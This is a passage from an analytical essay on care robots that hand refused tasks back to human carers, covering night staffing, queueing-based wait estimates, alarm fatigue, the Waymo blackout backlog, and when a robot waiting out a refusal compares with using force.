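The Norwegian nurses' average of 45 minutes is a useful comparison, although they worked in private homes and their tasks often took longer than a pad change. If both carers stay, they have about as much time as those nurses needed. If the home cuts one, the other has roughly half. These figures assume that the carers do nothing else, such as answering call bells or looking after someone who is ill. Two hours of such work would reduce them to 42 and 18 minutes. They also assume that no two residents refuse at once,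 so they don't show how long each would wait.

The critic's conclusion fits the last row best. The carer again has five minutes for each refusal, so there is little reason to expect her to use less force, and she now deals with almost all the refusals herself. In the middle row, the remaining carer has nearly five times as long per refusal as she had without the robot. She might well use less force, even though the home has kept half of the savings. But she no longer has a colleague to swap with when a resident takes a dislike to her.

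The robot could be the same in all three cases. The home decides whether to spend the freed time on the residents who refuse or use it to save on wages. A manufacturer therefore can't promise that a robot will reduce coercion without knowing how the buyer will staff its shifts.

The example also overstates the time a robot would free, because no robot can yet do those 180 contacts by itself and false pauses would use up some of that time. If somebody has to watch the machine throughout, as one caregiver predicted for lifting robots, the home frees no time.

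### What Japanese homes did

Japanese nursing homes provide some evidence on how employers respond to simpler robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 homes in 2017, 26% of which had at least one robot. The most common type monitored residents and alerted staff when someone got out of bed or fell. Others helped with lifting, moving or communication.

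Well-run homes might both buy more robots and keep more staff, so a simple comparison could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in local subsidies, which made robots cheaper in some prefectures than in others. They estimated that adopting robots led to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and that managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. A simple comparison showed only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither result suggests that the homes used robots to cut jobs.

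The long-stay homes in the sample could legally have had fewer care staff. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and these homes had one for every 1.2.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) followed homes over time and found that robots were associated with less restraint and fewer pressure ulcers. Care workers also put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers link the improvements in restraint and pressure ulcers especially to monitoring robots. Robots that helped residents move about were associated with more falls.

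This counts against the idea that robots inevitably leave the amount of coercion unchanged, but it doesn't test handing back refused care, because these robots weren't changing pads and handing residents who resisted back to staff. Restraint may have fallen for another reason, such as a bed sensor letting staff do without a belt. Japanese homes also have unusual reasons to keep their workers. The homes in the 2017 study were non-profit by law, charged regulated prices and struggled to recruit. A for-profit company in a place where staff are easier to find might prefer to cut the second carer.

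### A shift made up of refusals

Even when both carers stay, their work changes. In the example, each used to have about 100 contacts a night, and residents refused ten of them. Each carer still handles ten refusals, but robots now handle the other ninety contacts.

Those ninety included much of what makes the job bearable. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a paid job. Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024) apply the idea to robots in care work in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*. Drawing on earlier interviews, they point out that aides and nurses often value their relationships with the people they look after above anything else in the job. Some stay in badly paid work because of those relationships.

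Liedo and colleagues discuss the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe's example of a robot that lifts patients. The robot spares the nurse's back, but lifting a patient also lets her notice his mood and get to know him. A pad-changing robot would take over many such moments and leave the carer with those when somebody is frightened or angry, so she would spend the whole shift staying calm while people pushed her away.

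Employers can benefit from this work without paying for it or noticing it. Liedo and colleagues borrow the political theorist Joan Tronto's phrase "privileged irresponsibility" for the way people with more power can leave care to others and ignore what it involves. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its robot never forces anyone, while a low-paid night worker did the forcing. The argument is philosophical, and Liedo and colleagues did not measure the effects of shifting work in this way. But on their argument, some people gain from a hand-back and have little reason to ask what happens next.

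Constant exposure to refusals might also change how carers think about force. In their review, Doedens and colleagues found that psychiatric nurses tended to approve more of the coercive measures they used more often. This may be because nurses make more use of measures they already approve of, but familiarity may also make a measure seem less serious. The evidence on exhaustion is mixed, with one study in the review linking emotional exhaustion to greater approval of seclusion and another finding no association between burnout and how much coercion staff used. If familiarity does make coercion seem less serious, a rota that gives the same carer every refusal is a bad idea, even if she handles them well.

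Defenders of handing back can reply that a familiar person may not need force. Care assistants in England sometimes fetched a colleague whom the resident knew better. The Norwegian nurses wanted a "time account" that would let them build trust over many visits and stay longer when a patient resisted. A robot could help by calling the worker whom the woman usually accepts. If she was objecting to the robot, the change might then go ahead without a struggle.

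Knowing a resident well helps a carer find a gentler approach, but it can also make pressure easier to apply, because she knows how far she can push. Goodman and colleagues wondered whether the aides who lifted the man to his feet knew him well enough to tell protest from real distress, or simply didn't care.

The robot would also take over the ordinary contact through which residents and care workers get to know each other. If the care worker appears only after the woman has refused, the woman may learn to associate the worker with trouble. How well residents know the staff also depends on contracts. In Japan, all the growth in staff that Eggleston and colleagues attributed to robots was among workers on flexible, often part-time contracts. Part-timers who stay for years can know residents well, but a home that uses them to fill gaps may send a different person each night.

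A home could deal with this by leaving some of the easy work to people. If each of the two carers in the example kept 20 contacts that residents usually accept, they would have 38 minutes for each refusal instead of 48, but they would already have made a friendly visit to some of the residents who refused later that night.

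## How many calls one carer can answer at night

Even if carers have an average of 38 minutes for each refusal, residents may have to wait for one. Waits are likely to be longest at night, when homes have the fewest carers.

### Who is on duty

Countries regulate night staffing in different ways. England requires care homes to have enough suitable staff but sets no number. Australia changed its minimum care times in 2023 and began to require a registered nurse on site at all hours, as Smyth, Cain and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep in Residential Aged Care*, explain. Japan sets a minimum for the night itself, and a lower one for homes with a sensor at every bed that alerts staff when a resident gets up. These are the minimums for conventional nursing homes in 厚生労働省's *令和３年度介護報酬改定の概要*, the Japanese health ministry's summary of its 2021 rules:

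| Residents | Ordinary minimum of night workers | Minimum with a sensor at every bed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 to 60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61 to 80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 81 to 100 | 4 | 3.2 |

The home in the night scene, with one worker for 50 residents, would break Japan's ordinary staffing rule. If the home had sensors, that staffing could be legal for part of the night. A home can reach an average of 1.6 workers by keeping one on duty all night and a second for 60% of it, which leaves the first alone with up to 60 residents for the other 40%.

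Too few staff can also change when residents get their care. Smyth and colleagues searched the evidence to Australia's Royal Commission into aged care for references to sleep. Nursing representatives had told the Commission that managers expected night staff to wake residents at 5 a.m. and start washing them. If night staff didn't, the morning carers were openly angry, because the morning shift had no time to wash everyone properly. An advocacy group described a younger man who couldn't speak and sometimes wanted to sleep in. He resisted physically when staff got him up, and they labelled him "aggressive".

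Smyth and colleagues warn that people with bad experiences were more likely to write to the Commission, so the evidence can't show how common this is. It also predates the 2023 staffing rules. But it suggests that some refusals happen because care is timed to suit the rota rather than the resident. If a home told its robot to finish washing all the residents before the morning shift, the robot would provoke the same refusals and pass them to the night carer.

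### Japan's trade of sensors for staff

Japan pays nursing homes a bonus for having at least one night worker above the minimum, and has relaxed this requirement in steps. Under the first change, described in 厚生労働省's *介護ロボットの活用の促進*, homes with sensors for at least 15% of residents needed only 0.9 of an extra worker. In 2021 the ministry lowered that threshold to 10%. It also let homes with a sensor at every bed earn the bonus with 0.6 of an extra worker, or 0.8 for conventional homes that also used the lower staffing minimum.

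With both concessions, a conventional home with 50 residents and full sensor coverage needs 2.4 night workers to earn the bonus (1.6 plus 0.8), a fifth fewer than the three it used to need (two plus one).

In 2024 the ministry extended the lower minimum to geriatric health facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation. Their minimum fell from two night workers to 1.6, according to *介護老人保健施設等における見守り機器等を導入した場合の夜間における人員配置基準の緩和*. 厚生労働省's *「厚生労働大臣が定める夜勤を行う職員の勤務条件に関する基準」のテクノロジーを導入する場合の夜間の人員配置基準における留意点について* (2024) requires a facility to first try the sensors for at least three months with its ordinary number of staff, and a committee that includes night workers must check the results. The facility can't simply abolish night rounds. It also needs emergency staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes. They would arrive soon enough for most residents in a wet pad, but too late to help a carer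 who has one resident on the toilet and another half undressed.

The ministry's evaluations only partly support these cuts to minimum staffing. 厚生労働省's *テクノロジー活用等による生産性向上の取組に係る効果検証について* (2023) combines three years of tests in 111 facilities. According to a curve fitted to the results, direct care and rounds took 279 minutes without sensors and 246 minutes with a sensor at every bed. That is a saving of about 12%, while the staffing minimum for most homes fell by 20%.

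厚生労働省 tested full coverage more directly for its *介護ロボット等による生産性向上の取組に関する効果測定事業 報告書* (2025). Across eight nursing homes, it estimated that one night worker could look after about 1.3 times as many residents as before, which would roughly justify a 20% cut in night staff. But the figure ranged from 0.75 to 1.9 between homes, and in the home with the lowest figure, the time spent on each resident went up.

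In six of the eight homes, a second night worker stood by to help when calls overlapped. The estimate includes the minutes she spent helping, which averaged between 39 and 224 a night, but not the rest of the time she had to be in the building. A home that cut her post because of this estimate would leave the first carer without help when calls overlapped.

In the same evaluation, eight group homes for people with dementia tried to staff two units with 1.6 night workers. Only one managed it, by giving its two workers longer breaks. In the other seven, residents had become frailer and needed more care. Even the successful home reported that one worker alone struggled when several residents woke at once, especially if one was on another floor.

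Bed sensors save time mainly by making some rounds unnecessary. A pad-changing robot would save time on the changes residents accept, but a carer would still have to handle each refusal. If a government let homes with such robots cut their night staff, it would have to consider the refusals as well as the average time saved.

### How long a call waits

In the detection example, the sensitive detector produced 27 pauses in a night. For a rough estimate, suppose each pause leads to a call, one carer answers all the calls during an eight-hour shift, and a call takes 12 minutes on average, including the walk. The calls then take 324 of her 480 minutes, or 67.5% of her time.

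She still has a third of the night free, but residents will often have to wait, because calls don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives

mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × 12 minutes.

With a load of 0.675, that is about 25 minutes before she can start on a call. The same method gives the other figures here:

| Situation | Share of carers' time | Mean wait | Calls that wait over an hour |
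|---|---|---|---|
| One carer, 27 calls | 67.5% | 25 minutes | 13% |
| One carer, half the calls settled by leaving and returning | 34% | 6 minutes | 1% |
| One carer, about 16 calls from the strict detector | 40% | 8 minutes | 2% |
| Two carers, 27 calls | 34% each | Under 2 minutes | Almost none |
| One carer with half the night already taken up, 27 calls | 135% of what is left | Grows all night | Rises all night |

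When two carers are on duty, nobody waits unless both are busy. Removing one only doubles the work for the other, but it raises the mean wait from under two minutes to about 25. A legal minimum of 1.6 carers therefore averages the hours with two carers and the hours with one, when waits are much longer.

Having the robot leave after a refusal and try again later helps a great deal, because halving the calls cuts the wait by three quarters. But we can only guess how many refusals this would settle, because the interviews with English carers didn't measure how often the approach worked.

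False pauses are more harmful than they looked earlier, because each one also delays help for the other residents. The sensitive detector raises nine false alarms a night. If it raised none, the carer would have 18 calls and the mean wait would be about 10 minutes. These delays strengthen the case for letting the robot check for further resistance before it calls anyone. They are a weaker argument for the strict detector, which shortens the queue partly by overriding residents whose refusals would otherwise have gone to the carer.

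The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, that most are short and a few are long, and that the carer takes them in order and does nothing else. If every call took exactly 12 minutes, the mean wait would be half as long. The formula also assumes that the queue has been running for a long time, so waits would be somewhat shorter on a shift that starts with no calls waiting.

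Other factors would make the waits longer. Calls are unlikely to be independent, since one resident's shouting can wake the next. Staff told the Japanese evaluators that residents sometimes used to wake one another in a chain. Twelve minutes per call may also be too short. The Norwegian home nurses needed about 45 minutes, and even at 18 minutes each, 27 calls would fill the shift.

The least realistic assumption is that the carer has no other work. In the Japanese group home that reached 1.6, each night worker originally spent 218 of every 600 minutes (36%) on rounds and direct care. Adding 36% to 67.5% gives slightly more than a full shift, before breaks or record-keeping. A robot would take over some of that care, but nobody knows how much.

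If other work takes half the night, the carer has 240 minutes for calls that need 324, and about seven calls are still waiting by morning. Leaving and returning could cut the time needed to 162 minutes, which fits within the 240 available. But if the other work makes every call take twice as long to finish, residents would still wait about 50 minutes on average.

The carer can take the most urgent call first, using the time limits a nurse has set. This protects a resident with broken skin, but everyone else waits longer and the total work stays the same.

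It may be better to disturb residents less in the first place. In three homes, the Japanese operator Charm Care tried higher-absorbency pads, bed sensors and mattresses that turn residents automatically. In the evaluation by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, night-time pad changes fell from 2.2 to 1.4 per resident, and pressure-sore risk scores stayed the same or improved for about 90% of residents. If the robot's 200 contacts and all its pauses fell in the same proportion, the carer would get about 17 calls instead of 27, and the mean wait would drop to 9 minutes. Residents would also sleep better, which is why some of the Australian homes had already switched to pads that last eight hours.

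### Alerts that carers stop trusting

The queue calculation assumes the carer answers every call. But people who get many alerts that need no action may start to ignore them or answer more slowly, which is known as alarm fatigue.

In the Japanese evaluations, staff at one home reported that with sensors on all 20 residents, so many different alerts went off that they couldn't tell which ones mattered. Other staff often went to a room after an alert and found nothing wrong. In an anonymous survey for the 2023 evaluation, one complaint was that staff now also had to silence the sensors.

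Care staff did not respond to some alerts. In one group home, several sensors sounded at once amid the ordinary daytime noise and staff didn't notice. A colleague from the office happened to see the resident in the corridor. In another case, an alert went off for a resident who rarely left his room. Staff assumed he was moving to the commode and didn't check, but he had walked to the front door with his rubbish bin. Carers could likewise dismiss a robot's call about a real refusal.

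These are near misses and comments from interviews, so they can't show how quickly carers lose trust in alerts or how many false alarms they will tolerate. At the end of the 2025 evaluation, though, 46 of the 52 staff who took part wanted to keep using the sensors.

The home with 20 sensors dealt with the noise by turning on sound only for residents who were likely to fall. A care robot could use a loud alert for an unusual refusal or a possible injury, and send routine notes silently. But a home shouldn't mute a resident's alerts just because she refuses often. She may be the resident whom the current care suits least, and staff would stop hearing about her.

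Overlapping calls can also endanger a resident who hasn't refused anything. Before one nursing home installed its sensors, a worker left a resident on the toilet to answer a call from another room. By the time she returned, he had moved himself into his wheelchair and reached the washbasin, and he was trying to get out. A carer can't learn from the robot's message whether the person she is already with is safe to leave, so she needs a quick way to reply that she can't come yet.

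### When every machine asks at once

The largest failure of a system that stops and asks a human involved robotaxis. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from a remote worker when a situation is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including traffic lights.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes also asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked and created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

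According to SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

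Waymo noted that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. A care home could be misled in the same way if it tested its robots only on ordinary nights. Calls could surge when a fire alarm wakes everybody, a stomach bug spreads through a corridor, or a software update makes every robot more sensitive. The home should test what happens when ten robots call within a few minutes, and should have a way to postpone all non-urgent care on such a night.

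In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue of requests may have worsened the delays. He bases this on what he had seen elsewhere in the industry. If a company doesn't sort, assign and reassign requests well, delays can grow beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause. He suggests that the order in which the company freed the robotaxis may also have mattered, because some were blocking others.

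Smith also argues that a car waiting in a traffic lane has not reached a safe state. If it stops there until a human helps, it arguably shouldn't count as fully able to drive itself, even under limited conditions. The same reasoning applies to a care robot that leaves a woman uncovered while it waits for a carer. The robot depends on a prompt answer, so the home can't treat it as working alone.

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by making its cars request help less often, giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most important problems first. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company refused to disclose how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell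 how the system would cope with the next surge in requests. Anyone buying care robots with remote support should ask for the same figures before signing a contract.

Care homes shouldn't copy the main fix for self-driving cars, which is better software that lets the car act "more decisively". Such software can often detect whether a dark junction is clear, but it can't give a robot permission to continue after a resident refuses. A robot that acted more decisively then would be overriding the resident.

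The comparison with Waymo fails in other ways too. A paused care robot doesn't block a street, and someone in the building can walk to the room. But Waymo could tell its cars to pull over and suspend its service until the power came back. A care home can put off some washing for a night, but its residents will still need clean pads.

### Putting a price on each question

If the carer's time is scarce, the robot should take that into account before calling her. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) develops a way for a feeding robot to consider a helper's effort before asking for help. The robot can choose among six ways of spearing a piece of food, or ask the person it is feeding which one to use. Asking helps it pick up unfamiliar food but takes effort from the person.

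For each piece of food, the robot estimates how likely each method is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. It then compares its two best methods and asks if

(best case for the second method − worst case for the first) > weight × predicted workload.

For example, suppose the robot gives its first choice a 0.7 chance of success and its second 0.6, each with a margin of 0.2 either way. The best case for the second is 0.8 and the worst case for the first is 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. With a predicted workload of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5, the penalty for asking is 0.2. The gap is larger than the penalty, so the robot asks. After more practice, the margins might shrink to 0.05. The gap is then zero, and the robot picks up the food without asking.

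An online study to predict the workload included 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. Participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two, and in some rounds they did so while adding numbers or transcribing a video. They then rated how demanding this was. The group with real or simulated limitations reported a slightly higher workload, averaging 0.40 compared with 0.36 for the others.

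Banerjee and colleagues then tested the rule with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, using banana, carrot and melon. The robot picked up food 26% more successfully than a version that never asked, and it increased people's workload 47% less than a version that always asked. In most trials it asked about the soft banana and picked up the other two by itself. The participant with multiple sclerosis found every version easy, perhaps because they were used to asking for help every day.

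In that study, the person who answered the question was also the one who got the food. In a care home the carer answers, and much of the burden falls on other residents, who wait longer. The queue example shows roughly how much longer. With one carer and 27 calls, a 28th raises the mean wait from 25 to 28 minutes, which adds about 83 minutes to the other 27 residents' combined wait. If leaving and returning has already halved the calls, one more adds only about 10 minutes. A sensible penalty for calling the carer would therefore rise and fall with the length of the queue, and it would be lower for a question than for a visit.

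But a penalty for calling the carer must never let the robot carry on after a resident refuses. When the penalty for asking a question is too high, the feeding robot acts on its best guess, and a bad guess means a dropped piece of banana. If a pad-changing robot used the same rule, the penalty would be highest on the busiest nights, so the robot would override residents' refusals when the home was shortest of staff. Its makers could describe this as saving the carer's time.

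Lowering the penalty for calling a carer wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule measures whether the robot knows how to do the task. A strong robot may be almost certain that it can change the pad while the woman struggles. The gap in the formula would then be zero or less, and the robot wouldn't call anyone even if the penalty were zero.

The designers therefore have to remove carrying on from the robot's options after a refusal. The penalty for calling a carer can still help the robot decide whether to leave and come back later, send a note, ask a question or call someone to the room. That penalty needs an upper limit, or a busy home could leave the same woman wet every night because other calls always took priority. Once the nurse's time limit runs out, the robot should call however long the queue is, though nobody may come if seven calls are already waiting.

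## What the robot does at home when nobody answers

In a care home, a call at 02:40 may wait in a queue, but somebody is in the building. Suppose instead that the woman lives in her own flat, where the robot has just covered her again after she pushed it away. Her husband may be asleep in the next room and too frail to turn her. Her daughter lives two hours away and silences her phone at night. A nurse doesn't come until 08:00. An alarm centre would answer, but it may have nobody to send. If the woman is widowed and has no alarm service, the robot may have nobody to call.

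### Relatives who answer

Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2021), in *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, interviewed ten family carers who had looked after 13 people with dementia between them. The carers had forced washing or other hygiene on the person in nine of the 13 cases and locked the person in the house in six. In eight cases they had also tried waiting to see what happened.

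Most of the carers interviewed had respected the person's wishes until something went wrong, such as a fall or a visit from the police. After that, they usually put safety first. They felt responsible around the clock and feared that others would blame them for an accident. Carers who lived elsewhere coped better because they could leave, and those who shared decisions with others felt less stress. The nurses who recruited the carers looked for people with experience of such conflicts, so we can't tell from the interviews how common force is.

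Relatives may be more willing than professionals to use force. *Implementation and effectiveness of an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment* (Ponstein, Erkens et al., 2025) cites research on people with dementia at home in which family and other informal carers used involuntary treatment in 73.6% of cases, nurses in 57.9% and GPs in 13.6%. The percentages overlap because more than one of them could be involved in the same case, and the difference may partly reflect the many more hours relatives are there. But a 2026 review, *Barriers and Facilitators for Caregivers Providing Involuntary Oral Care*, reports that relatives would also clean a resisting person's teeth more often than professionals would.

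A robot that wakes the husband may be calling the person most likely to restrain his wife by the wrists. But he also knows her best, and his voice alone may calm her. The robot can't predict which will happen, but if his sleep has been interrupted three nights in a row, it should probably try somebody else first.

### What an alarm centre can do

Many older people already have a button or pendant that connects them to a telecare centre. These centres answer quickly. Camden Council in London, for example, aims to answer 97.5% of calls within a minute and 99% within three minutes. But a wet or frightened person may need someone to come to their home, and these targets don't measure how long that takes.

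Getting a carer to the home takes much longer. According to *Older People Negotiating Independence and Safety in Everyday Life Using Technology*, home-care workers usually respond to these alarms, and they may arrive at once or after several hours, depending on how many are working, where they are and whether they are already with another patient. These times are for the whole day, and a night shift with fewer workers is unlikely to be faster.

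The person who answers also varies. *Maybe we should talk about it anyway* describes the arrangements in two municipalities. In one, the home-care nurse on duty took the call and often knew the caller. In the other, a private centre that served many municipalities took the call. Its staff were not health workers and usually didn't know the caller. They mostly rang the home-care nurse, who then visited.

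*Informal Caregivers’ Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare* tested a service that only sent a notification to the family carer's phone, with nobody in between. Another service had medical staff at a call centre day and night, who could contact the family or send an ambulance, the fire brigade or the police. These emergency services would not normally come to change a pad. A council service with its own mobile staff is better suited to that kind of help. Stevenage Borough Council's *Care Connect performance report* for 2024–25 records that its responders went out to 148 falls and 271 physical health problems.

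Most alarm calls need no visit. In a Czech study, *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, 216 people set off 4,409 alarms, of which 55.3% were accidental and only 16.6% required the alarm centre to intervene. Taking Care, a British alarm company, answered 1.48 million calls in 2024 and resolved 58,656 emergencies, or about one for every 25 calls. Alarm fatigue is therefore a risk at home as well as in care homes.

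The call may also fail to connect. Britain is moving its telephone network to digital lines, with a deadline of January 2027. In the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* survey, about a fifth of 63 councils had upgraded fewer than half of their alarms, or none. Nearly three quarters used devices that relied at least partly on mobile networks. A care robot needs to detect when a call has failed to connect, rather than gone unanswered, so that it can try another route immediately.

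### A timer that ends in force

The no-answer rule is what the robot does when its call has gone unanswered for a set time. It has five main choices:

- wait, and offer the same care again later
- withdraw for the night and record the refusal
- call more people, such as a neighbour or the nurse on call
- call the emergency services
- carry on with the task

Designers can combine the first four. In the fifth, the robot asks for help, waits 15 minutes and then changes the pad. This has some appeal to an engineer because it guarantees the job gets done.

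But almost nothing has changed between 02:40 and 02:55, except that the daughter hasn't picked up. The woman still doesn't want the robot near her, and her skin is barely worse. If the robot resumes now, it is treating the daughter's silence as permission to overpower her mother.

The daughter's silence can't count as approval for force. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody raises any, silence counts as agreement because the people there heard the question, could easily have objected and had the right to decide. The daughter was asleep and heard nothing. Even if she had answered, she couldn't responsibly have approved force over the phone.

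The daughter's failure to answer within 15 minutes doesn't justify using force on the woman. If danger could justify force, it would do so whether or not her daughter answered, and waiting 15 minutes doesn't create a danger that wasn't there. A defender of the timer might point out that doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for a relative, but those patients are in danger and have not refused.

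The daughter might also have accepted the timer when she set up the robot. The permission would then come from a form she signed months earlier. This has the same weakness as a care home manager's advance approval, because neither she nor the manager could know what would be happening on the night.

A timer also rewards bad service, because the robot carries on more often, and completes more pad changes, when the alarm centre is slow to answer. A company could raise its success rate by cutting its night staff.

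### The case against always withdrawing

If the robot may never continue after a refusal, it could withdraw whenever nobody answers. On a single night this usually does little harm. But if the woman refuses at 02:40 every night and the nurse comes at 08:00, she spends more than 37 hours a week in a wet pad. The robot's log for the week would show seven correct pauses and seven unanswered calls, and it would also be evidence of neglect.

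People who live alone have the most to lose when nobody answers, particularly if the robot has replaced someone who used to visit. A British case shows how even much simpler equipment can replace a person. A stroke in 1999 severely limited Elaine McDonald's mobility, and a bladder condition made her need to urinate two or three times a night. She was not incontinent, and a carer helped her to a commode. In 2008 her council proposed giving her incontinence pads instead, which would save about £22,000 a year. She called this an intolerable affront to her dignity.

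The UK Supreme Court decided for the council by four to one in *R (McDonald) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2011). The majority accepted that pads would give McDonald more privacy and protect her from injury on the way to the commode. Lady Hale, who dissented, thought it irrational to confuse a need for help to reach the commode with a need for protection from uncontrollable bodily functions. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of McDonald's right to respect for private life in *McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014). The magazine Community Care reported that the violation covered only a period of almost a year in which the council had withdrawn her night care without following the law.

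McDonald could decide for herself, and she wanted the help that the council took away. Her case is still a warning, because a council under the same financial pressure could replace a night carer with a pad-changing robot. The robot would be much better than pads alone on nights when the person accepted the change, but if she refused, she would have only the pad.

This is a serious objection to letting the robot withdraw without limit, but it doesn't justify letting it use force. The seven bad nights happened because nobody came, and the robot can report that during the day, when people are awake. It should therefore count the nights when nobody came as well as the hours. After the second or third such night, the daytime care service should have to respond, even if each refusal looked minor.

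### Four tasks

How long a person can safely wait depends on the task. Clinical studies rarely report harm per hour of waiting, so the figures below are only a rough guide to how fast the danger grows.

The sources disagree about how quickly a wet pad damages skin. *Care of incontinence-associated dermatitis in older adults*, a report of a 2026 trial, cites earlier work in which skin damage first appears after 10 to 15 minutes of contact with urine, faeces or moisture. But *Bacterial invasion into the epidermis of rats with sodium lauryl sulphate‐irritated skin* distinguishes between urine, which causes mild irritation, and liquid stool, whose digestive enzymes break down the skin's barrier.

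Garcia-Ruiz, Torres-Bautista and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Sociodemographic Factors and Incontinence Care Practices*, followed incontinent residents of ten Spanish care homes for six weeks. Those who developed dermatitis averaged 3.94 pad changes a day and the others averaged 3.62, a difference that could easily be chance. So an extra change may matter less than people assume. But the researchers counted changes and didn't time individual delays, and staff may change residents with sore skin more often.

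If a woman has healthy skin and her pad is wet with urine, a few hours' delay will probably cause discomfort and perhaps some redness that fades. Force can cause bruises and fear, which are worse, so it is clearly better for the robot to withdraw and offer again. If she is lying in liquid stool with broken skin, she needs a person much sooner.

**Turning someone at risk of pressure ulcers.** The International Guideline's *Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* (2025) suggests turning most people at risk every two or three hours if they have a suitable mattress. It advises against routinely leaving four to six hours between turns. The Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario's *Recommendation 2.0 Evidence Profile* suggests turning them every two to four hours.

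The evidence behind these intervals is very weak. In the five trials that compared two-hourly turning with longer intervals, 56 of 1,525 people turned every two hours developed pressure injuries, as did 67 of 1,518 people turned every four to six hours. Turning people more often could have a large benefit or none. Frequent turning also disturbs sleep and can hurt.

These trials compared whole turning schedules, not single missed turns. If carers last turned the woman at 23:40 and she refuses at 02:40, she will have gone eight hours and 20 minutes without being turned by the time the nurse arrives, longer than any interval in the trials. Early redness can fade, but an open ulcer may take months to heal. Turning her by force could also cause the damage that turning is meant to prevent, because a struggle produces a lot of friction and shear, which injure skin. Carers following the guideline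 lift people rather than drag them for the same reason.

The robot might offer something smaller, such as shifting a pillow under one hip. The guideline recommends small movements like this when a full turn isn't possible, although they don't replace a full turn. If she refuses that too, the robot should leave her alone and keep trying to reach a nurse.

How long an insulin dose can wait depends on the person. Someone with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and missed doses can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or sometimes sooner. Someone with type 2 diabetes who takes one long-acting dose a day can often wait longer. The prescriber has to specify how long the dose can wait and at what blood sugar level it becomes urgent.

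Insulin can't be removed once it has been injected. If the robot forces a full dose on a woman who then refuses breakfast, her blood sugar may fall far enough to cause a seizure or kill her. If she jerks away halfway through, the robot may not know how much went in, and a second injection could be an overdose. Delay can also be fatal, so the robot should call a nurse or doctor well before the limit runs out, and call an ambulance if she becomes drowsy or confused in a way that is new for her.

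**Lifting someone from the floor.** Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 for a year, mostly in Cambridge. They recorded 265 falls, and in 143 of them the person was alone and couldn't get up without help. At least 40 of those 143 left someone on the floor for an hour or more, and 26 for more than two hours. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait, though the study was small and the true figure could be anywhere from two to 31. Many people had call alarms but didn't use them.

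Lying on the floor for a long time can lead to dehydration, hypothermia, infection and skin damage, according to *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*. Muscle can also break down and harm the kidneys. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* reports that falls cause 56.9% of cases of this muscle breakdown in older people, and that 68.9% of these patients develop acute kidney injury in hospital.

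*Getting up With Lateral Thinking* cites a study in which half of the people who had lain on the floor for over an hour died within six months, even if the fall hadn't injured them. Some of them were probably already very ill, which may be why they couldn't get up. Researchers don't agree on when the danger starts. *Concept of the term long lie* cites studies that set the threshold at 15 minutes, an hour or seven hours.

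Delay is more dangerous here than with a wet pad, but the case for overriding a refusal is hardly stronger. A woman who screams when the robot takes hold of her may have a broken hip, and lifting her could make the injury worse. If nobody in the family answers, the robot should call an ambulance. Until the ambulance comes, the robot can stay with her, talk to her and cover her with a blanket if she lets it. An air mattress would protect her better than the floor, but getting her onto one also means moving her.

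### When waiting becomes worse than force

A simple formula makes the comparison between delay and force explicit. Let *c* be the harm of forcing the care and *h* the harm of each hour's delay. After *t* hours, the delay has done *h* × *t* of harm, which equals the harm of force when

t* = c / h.

This is the break-even waiting time. In an invented example, forcing care on the woman counts as 20 units of harm, and she first refuses at 02:40:

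| Situation | Harm per hour | Break-even wait | Time reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad wet with urine, healthy skin | 2 | 10 hours | 12:40 |
| Missed turn, high risk of ulcers | 4 | 5 hours | 07:40 |
| Liquid stool, broken skin | 8 | 2.5 hours | 05:10 |

The nurse who comes at 08:00 is in good time to change the wet pad, but 20 minutes late to turn the person and nearly three hours late to change the soiled pad.

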